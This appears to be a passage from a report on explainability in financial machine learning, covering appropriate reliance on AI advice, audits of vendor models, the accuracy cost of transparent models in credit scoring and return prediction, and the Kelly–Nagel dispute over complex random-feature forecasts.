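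The gain from counterfactuals is less reassuring than it looks, because the reported increase in reliance came when the AI was right. Following good advice and resisting bad advice are different abilities. To measure them, studies such as *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which also uses loan applications, have people decide alone first and then again after seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such research, lists two measures that separate the cases:

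relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications. At first, the officer is wrong and the AI right in 20 of them, and the officer is right and the AI wrong in 10. Without explanations, the officer switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 and keeps their own in 6 of the 10, so both measures are 60%. With explanations, the officer switches in 18 of the 20 but keeps their own answer in only 3 of the 10. The officer's accuracy rises by three percentage points, but they catch half as many of the AI's errors, which is a worse result for a bank that employs people to catch those errors.

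Earlier studies that Cau and Spano summarise give mixed results on which explanations lead people to rely on wrong AI advice. In an income-prediction task, explanations based on features tended to increase reliance on wrong advice. In a stock-trading task, when the AI was confident and wrong, people relied on it more after seeing similar past examples than after seeing explanations based on features or rules. So the best kind of explanation may depend on the task. Most participants in this research are crowd workers, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, so there is much less evidence about professional traders and loan officers.

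Replacing people with language models is cheaper but risky. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a simulator can bypass the explanation and may predict the right output from the inputs alone. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses a control that would help in either kind of study. Its judges estimate the size of a model's error, once with SHAP values and accuracy figures and once with a written narrative added, so any improvement must come from the narrative. A bank could run the same comparison with its own staff on old cases, including many in which the model was wrong, and record how confident people feel separately from how well they decide.

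### Models bought from vendors

A bank or fund that buys a model often gets neither its code nor its training data. It is still responsible for the results, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports for Singapore. Banks there compensate by testing vendor models on varied data sets and scenarios. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* reports that the proposals preceding the new guidelines included tests on the institution's own data, with extra testing where the vendor discloses too little.

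A client who can submit inputs and see outputs can check much of the explanation. Shapley values with a fixed baseline require only the model's outputs, so a client could calculate trend's share in the toy model without seeing the formula. If the client gets 62.5% and the vendor reports 100%, either the vendor's share is wrong or the vendor used another baseline, so the contract should require the vendor to state its baseline. If the model has many features, the client can group them or estimate their shares from random samples.

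The client can test the regime label in a similar way, with pairs of inputs on either side of its threshold. If the forecast barely moves when the label changes, as in the toy model, the label exaggerates the change. If the vendor scores only real companies, the client has to look for pairs that are nearly alike, which is a much weaker test.

Other checks, such as swapping the gate's weights or retraining the network with another seed, require access to the model that the client lacks. The client also cannot tell whether the vendor's training data included the years covered by a backtest, so the only reliable evidence of performance is forecasts that the vendor delivered before the outcomes were known. An independent expert could fill some of these gaps by auditing the model under a confidentiality agreement, if the contract allows it.

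Vendors also change their models. Fintech News Singapore describes updates that reach a firm automatically, without its approval. The MAS review found that banks ask for notice of new versions, but that a vendor may not mention changes it considers immaterial. The client can detect many of these changes by submitting the same saved inputs every week and comparing the new outputs and explanations with the previous ones. If an update affects 1% of inputs, a random set of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected input. One run per input is enough if the model always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's answers vary even without an update, so the client has to run each input many times and compare how often each answer appears.

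## Where accuracy and transparency conflict

A firm that cannot confirm an explanation of its model can switch to a model that people can follow. This is often described as trading accuracy for transparency, but the slogan does not tell the firm how much accuracy it would lose. That loss can be measured:

cost of transparency = performance of the best unrestricted model − performance of the best model that people can follow

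Both performances are out of sample. The cost can be zero, or even negative if the restriction stops a model from fitting noise.

### Measuring the cost fairly

The toy model shows how easily a tester can get this wrong. Suppose m is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the tester allows only additive models, in which each feature has a separate effect, the best approximation to m(2 − 3v) is 0.5m, which explains 25% of the variance of the forecasts. A two-line rule, 1.25m in calm markets and −0.25m in a crisis, explains 81%. The original formula explains all of it and is just as easy to read. Transparency therefore appears to lose 75%, 19% or none of the explained variance, depending on which readable form the tester tries.

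A fair comparison also requires the same features, training data, test period and tuning effort for both models. Researchers often spend far more time tuning the network than the regression it is compared with. They also need to train each network with several random seeds, because the gain from one lucky seed can be larger than the true difference between the models. Finally, they need to deduct trading costs, since a more flexible model often generates more trades.

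Even a fair test may need a lot of data. If the toy formula explained 1% of the variance of real returns, the additive version would explain 0.25%. A tester would need about 1,000 independent observations for a good chance of detecting the difference, or about 20 years of weekly forecasts for one asset. A bank seeking the explainability waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose would face the same problem in showing that its complex model was significantly better.

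### Credit decisions

Lenders can use several readable models besides scorecards. An additive model replaces a scorecard's bands of income, debt and so on with smooth curves, and some versions add a few interactions between pairs of features, which a person can inspect as charts. Boosted trees add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Lenders can constrain them so that, for example, higher income never lowers the score. The constraint guarantees the direction of an effect but not its size, so these trees are only partly transparent.

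The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models is often small. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, describe a competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to predict whether home-equity credit lines would be repaid and to explain their predictions. Their team found that deep neural networks and simple linear methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 data sets from credit and other fields. After 68,500 training runs with extensive tuning, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

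A small difference in AUROC can still be worth money. Suppose 10% of 100,000 applicants would default, and a lender approves the 80,000 with the best scores. If the scores of good and bad borrowers are normally distributed, a scorecard with an AUROC of 0.78 lets through about 4,580 defaulters, and a network with 0.80 lets through about 4,250. If the lender loses $5,000 on each default, the network saves it around $1.6 million.

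Alonso and Carbó (2021) made a related calculation at the Bank of Spain in *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default*. Using data from a large Spanish bank, they estimated that boosted trees would reduce its required capital by 12.4% to 17% compared with a penalised logistic regression. That is a large benefit for the bank, but an additive model, which can fit the flexible curves the regression lacked, might have closed part of the gap. The estimate therefore doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a transparent model. Alonso and Carbó also found that more complex algorithms did not always predict better.

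### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument against accepting opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose features already have a clear meaning. Interpretable models also help developers find errors in their data, which can make the next version more accurate.

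She objects to post-hoc explanations because they cannot be perfectly faithful. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user usually does not know which.

Rudin also argues that good readable models should exist, because a data set often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If these models are numerous and varied enough, people can probably follow at least one of them. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would make developers report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

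The argument that an accurate, readable model exists is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular data set, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take considerable effort. Readability is also a matter of degree. An additive model with 200 correlated features has 200 charts, and few loan officers could use them to predict the model's decision.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) pose a more direct challenge in *Unpacking the Black Box*, which models a regulator who can either limit lenders to fully transparent algorithms or allow complex ones and check them selectively. Allowing complex models is better if they perform well enough and the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's. In the paper's consumer lending data, complex models checked with tools aimed at a specific harm, such as racial disparities, did better for both lender and regulator than simple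 transparent models. Standard explanations of a model's average behaviour worked less well as a basis for regulation.

This objection answers Rudin only where the complex model is better. It doesn't refute her milder proposal, because a regulator cannot know whether complexity is worth allowing until someone has built and tested a serious interpretable alternative. For ordinary credit data, the evidence gives lenders good reason to build that alternative first.

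### Return prediction

The case for complexity is stronger in return prediction. The standard reference is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* by Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), who forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks with data from 1957 to 2016. They measured the share of variation in returns that each method predicted out of sample, compared with a forecast of zero:

| Method | Out-of-sample R² |
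|---|---|
| Linear regression on size, value and momentum | 0.16% |
| Additive model with curves | 0.19% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.33% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |

The additive model allowed nonlinear effects but no interactions, and it barely improved on a linear model with three variables. Trees and networks, which allow interactions, roughly doubled the R². Gu and colleagues therefore attributed the gains mainly to interactions between features. The methods largely agreed on which features mattered most, including momentum, liquidity and volatility, so the networks were opaque mainly in how they combined familiar inputs.

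These figures exclude trading costs. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, found that the profits of deep-learning strategies shrank considerably when the strategies excluded very small or distressed companies, and fell further after reasonable trading costs. An investor who cannot trade those companies' shares cheaply would give up less profit by using a simpler model.

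A study from March 2026 shows how much the answer depends on the kind of network. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, tested 16 models on daily data for futures on bonds, commodities, energy, currencies and share indices. Every model produced positions directly, and the researchers trained each one to maximise the portfolio's Sharpe ratio. They averaged the positions from the ten seeds that did best on validation data. The Sharpe ratios in the test years, before costs, included these:

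| Model | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), a linear model of the latest values | 0.89 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.77 |
| iTransformer | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Mamba2 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.66 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| LSTM with variable selection | 2.70 | 2.61 | 1.88 | 2.40 |

The best LSTM, a network that updates a memory as it reads a series, beat the linear model by 1.63, far more than chance would explain over 15 years. The lead was 2.55 in 2015–2019 but 0.53 in 2020–2024, so a firm that used one five-year period to estimate how much performance it would lose by choosing a transparent model could be badly wrong about the next. Some opaque networks, including iTransformer, did worse than the linear model.

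Trading costs do not seem to reverse the result. The best LSTM traded 2.7 times as much as the linear model but earned 3.1 times the return. When Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues deducted costs of up to 0.05% per trade, the leading models kept the same ranking. They put typical costs for these futures at about 0.01%.

The comparison is less convincing as a measure of how much performance is lost by choosing a transparent model, because all the readable models were linear. It did not include a nonlinear additive model, a small decision tree or a standard trend-following rule, any of which might have narrowed the gap.

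Adding variable selection raised the LSTM's Sharpe ratio from 1.48 to 2.40 by filtering out noise, although Hertel and colleagues found that variable selection weights are a poor guide to what drives a series. The same addition lowered the Sharpe ratio of a newer kind of LSTM from 1.79 to 1.69.

### The virtue-of-complexity dispute

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argue that a forecaster should use far more parameters than there are observations. This is a much stronger claim than that complex models sometimes outperform simpler ones. It has attracted attention from investors as well as academics because Bryan Kelly works at both Yale and the investment firm AQR.

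Their best-known experiment forecast the US stock market's monthly return from 15 standard variables, such as the dividend-price ratio, interest rates and the latest market return. The researchers turned these into as many as 12,000 random features, each of the form

Sᵢ = sin(ωᵢ · G)

where G contains the 15 variables and ωᵢ is a list of random weights. A regression then fitted one coefficient to each feature, using only the last 12 months of data. The forecast determined how much to invest in the market the next month. According to Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, the most complex version had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 a year. Its alpha, the return that exposure to the market does not explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9.

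With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many solutions fit the training data exactly. The method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which keeps the forecasts from becoming extreme. Suppose the training data is a single month with a return of 1%, and every feature equals 1 in that month. A model with one feature needs a coefficient of 1, while a model with 100 features gives each a coefficient of 0.01. If each feature is then randomly 1 or −1 in the next month, the first model forecasts plus or minus 1%. The second forecasts an average of 100 random signs, typically about 0.1% from zero, so the extra features shrink the forecast without adding any information about returns.

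Kelly and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the expected Sharpe ratio rises with complexity because a larger model can approximate an unknown relationship more closely. The result applies to models that leave out part of the true relationship. In *Virtue of Complexity*, a university seminar on the dispute, Yang (2025) notes that the Sharpe ratio tends to fall with complexity when the model includes every true signal. Kelly warns that the result is "not license to add arbitrary predictors".

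### What the 12,000 features were doing

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the trained model computes. When a regression has more features than observations and no penalty, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data (the weights need not add up to one). The weight on each past month depends on how similar the predictors were then to their values now. For random features of this kind, the similarity of two months is approximately

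exp(−2 × d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' lists of 15 variables.

Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the most similar month in a 12-month window is usually the latest one. The model therefore puts the most weight on recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy. It also takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile, because larger moves make the months less similar. If d² between this month and last month is 0.1, their similarity is 0.82. If the predictors move twice as far, d² rises to 0.4 and the similarity falls to 0.45. With one month of training data, these similarities would be the weights.

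Nagel wrote a simple rule that does much the same:

forecast = (0.05 / σ²) × Σₖ (12 − k)/78 × rₜ₋ₖ, for k from 0 to 11

where rₜ₋ₖ is the market return k months ago and σ² is the average variance of the predictors over the window. In Nagel's version of the data, the complex strategy's alpha had a t-statistic of 2.4. After Nagel allowed for the simple rule's returns as well as the market's, it fell to 0.9, and the alpha itself fell by about two thirds. The simple rule also had the higher information ratio, 0.39 against 0.26. On this evidence, transparency had a negative cost.

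The remaining third of the alpha could be real, since a t-statistic of 0.9 does not show that it is zero. But Nagel also tested whether the model had learned from the returns that momentum was profitable. When he altered the returns so that they tended to reverse, the model still produced a momentum strategy, which lost money. When he removed most of the information from the predictors but kept their persistence and the timing of their volatility, the abnormal returns hardly changed.

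Nagel's explanation changes what the original result means, though the strategy's historical returns stay the same. Kelly and colleagues wrote that the strategy "learns to divest leading up to recessions", which suggests that it found an early warning in economic data. According to Nagel, it cut its positions because predictors become volatile around recessions, and would have done so whether or not that was profitable. An investor would expect quite different future returns under the two explanations. Under Nagel's, the strategy depends on momentum in the whole market, and Nagel finds that almost all the gains came before the 1970s.

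Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion with an even simpler rival. They added an intercept, a constant term that lets the model forecast the average return, and compared the result with a strategy that sets its position by the average return of the past 12 months. Their Sharpe ratios, for returns scaled by past volatility, were:

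| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Follow the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 random features | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Once Guo and colleagues controlled for the 12-month average, the complex model had no significant alpha in any period. They also ran the model 100 times with its features replaced by stretches of features from randomly chosen dates. The Sharpe ratio with the real features was only at the 33rd percentile of those runs. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that heavily penalised random-feature forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the 12-month average.

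The number 12,000 overstates the model's complexity. A model's effective degrees of freedom measure how strongly its fitted values respond to the training data. With 12 observations, they cannot exceed 12, however many coefficients the regression has. When Guo and colleagues used past data to choose the penalty, the effective degrees of freedom were typically about 2.5, which is close to a constant plus one or two adjustable numbers.

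### The reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. Yang summarises three of their answers to Nagel. First, when they tested artificial predictors that kept the persistence and correlations of the real ones but had no connection with returns, the predictive power disappeared. Second, they consider it unsurprising that a model fails when somebody replaces the returns it is meant to predict. Third, they see the momentum rule as a simple summary of what the complex model found.

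The first answer and Nagel's experiment could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Nagel's artificial predictors became volatile at the same times as the real ones. If Kelly and Malamud's did not, their model would have lost its volatility timing, which Nagel argues was part of what made money. The second answer is weaker, because a model that learns from returns should at least stop betting on momentum when the training data contain reversals. The word "distillation" is fair if researchers found the rule through the complex model and would otherwise have missed it, but an investor who now has the rule does not need the 12,000 features.

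The dispute is also about how to measure performance. Nagel recounts that Buncic averaged the forecasts from different random draws before calculating the Sharpe ratio, and that the advantage of complexity then disappeared. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models in effect creates one large model. That is a reasonable point about the definition of complexity, but it makes the claim that complexity improves performance harder to test.

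Kelly and Malamud have also argued that failed forecasts do not show that returns are unpredictable. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) find that standard methods can greatly understate predictability, because a model with limited data cannot learn everything there is to learn. Bryzgalova (2026), in a discussion of *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, gives their lower bound as

true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L)

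where L measures how much the method overfits. If the out-of-sample R² is −1% and L is 4%, the true figure is at least 2.9%. That may encourage researchers to look for better methods, but an investor cannot trade on predictability that no available model has captured.

According to the newsletter AI Street, Kelly has described the original study as "proof of concept research", so the market-timing strategy was perhaps never a serious candidate for investment. Nagel's analysis is persuasive about that strategy, but it is much weaker evidence about models trained on thousands of stocks over decades, which have far more data to learn from.

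### Where the conflict is large

How much accuracy is lost to transparency depends largely on how the useful information is spread among the features. Suppose 100 independent features each have a correlation of 0.01 with returns. The best combination of all 100 has a correlation of 0.10, while the best combination of any five has about 0.02, so a person who can follow only five features loses more than three quarters of the accuracy. Now suppose two of the features have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, and the other 98 still have 0.01. The five strongest features together then reach 0.583, compared with 0.591 for all 100, a loss of about 1%.

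Ordinary credit data resemble the second case, because a few facts about debts and past repayments carry most of the information. Stock returns are closer to the first, but their signals also interact. Volatility forecasts fall between the two but rely heavily on recent volatility. *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models*, by de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues, describes relevance-based prediction, which forecasts volatility as a weighted average of past outcomes and can list the months that counted most. The paper cites earlier work by Czasonis and colleagues that found this method at least as accurate as neural networks. Nagel's analysis shows that the 12,000-feature model makes forecasts of the same form, although nobody designed it to be read that way.

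Replacing gradual weighting with hard assignment can also reduce accuracy, but the loss was small in Ye's volatility network. Using fewer inputs does not always make a model easy to interpret, either. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports that a portfolio model that selects a few factors achieves a higher Sharpe ratio than one that uses them all, but only when it can choose from a very large set. If the candidates are random combinations of company characteristics, even the selected few will be hard to interpret.

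### Relying on results without an explanation

Some successful investors trade on signals they do not fully understand. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that by 1997 more than half of the signals found at the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies could not be fully explained by its researchers. They traded on signals that passed their statistical tests, except the most absurd ones. Patterns with no obvious logic had an advantage because competitors were less likely to find them. According to Zuckerman, the firm's Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018.

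AQR was slower to accept this approach. Its co-founder Cliff Asness told the Financial Times in 2025 that the firm had "surrendered more to the machines". Aaron Brown, a former head of research on financial markets at AQR, sided with Kelly in a column for Advisor Perspectives (2025). Brown argues that a useless indicator only adds noise, which an investor can shrink statistically or diversify away over many trades.

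The argument works for Medallion because the fund diversified across very large numbers of short trades, which let its researchers learn fairly quickly whether a signal had stopped working. A strategy that changes its position in one market once a month makes only 12 decisions a year, so noise in its forecasts takes decades to average out. Jonathan Berk of Stanford called the market-timing results "virtually useless" for predicting returns, according to a Bloomberg report cited by AI Street.

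How long a track record has to be depends on its Sharpe ratio. The t-statistic of a strategy's average excess return is roughly

t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 reaches the usual t-statistic threshold of 2 after one year, while one with a ratio of 0.4 takes 25 years. If the investor demands a t-statistic of 3 because the manager tried many strategies, it takes about 2.25 and 56 years. The returns should come from real trading after costs, or at least from forecasts fixed before the outcomes were known, because testing enough strategies on noise will produce an impressive backtest.

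The record also has to beat that of a simple strategy that behaves similarly. For the random-feature model, the comparison was with momentum as well as holding the market. *Is sophistication a panacea? (2026)* compares such models with an even simpler benchmark, a forecast of zero. Proving a modest advantage takes a long time. If an opaque strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.3 higher than a transparent one's, and their returns have a 0.8 correlation, an investor needs about 18 years of results before the difference is likely to reach a t-statistic of 2.
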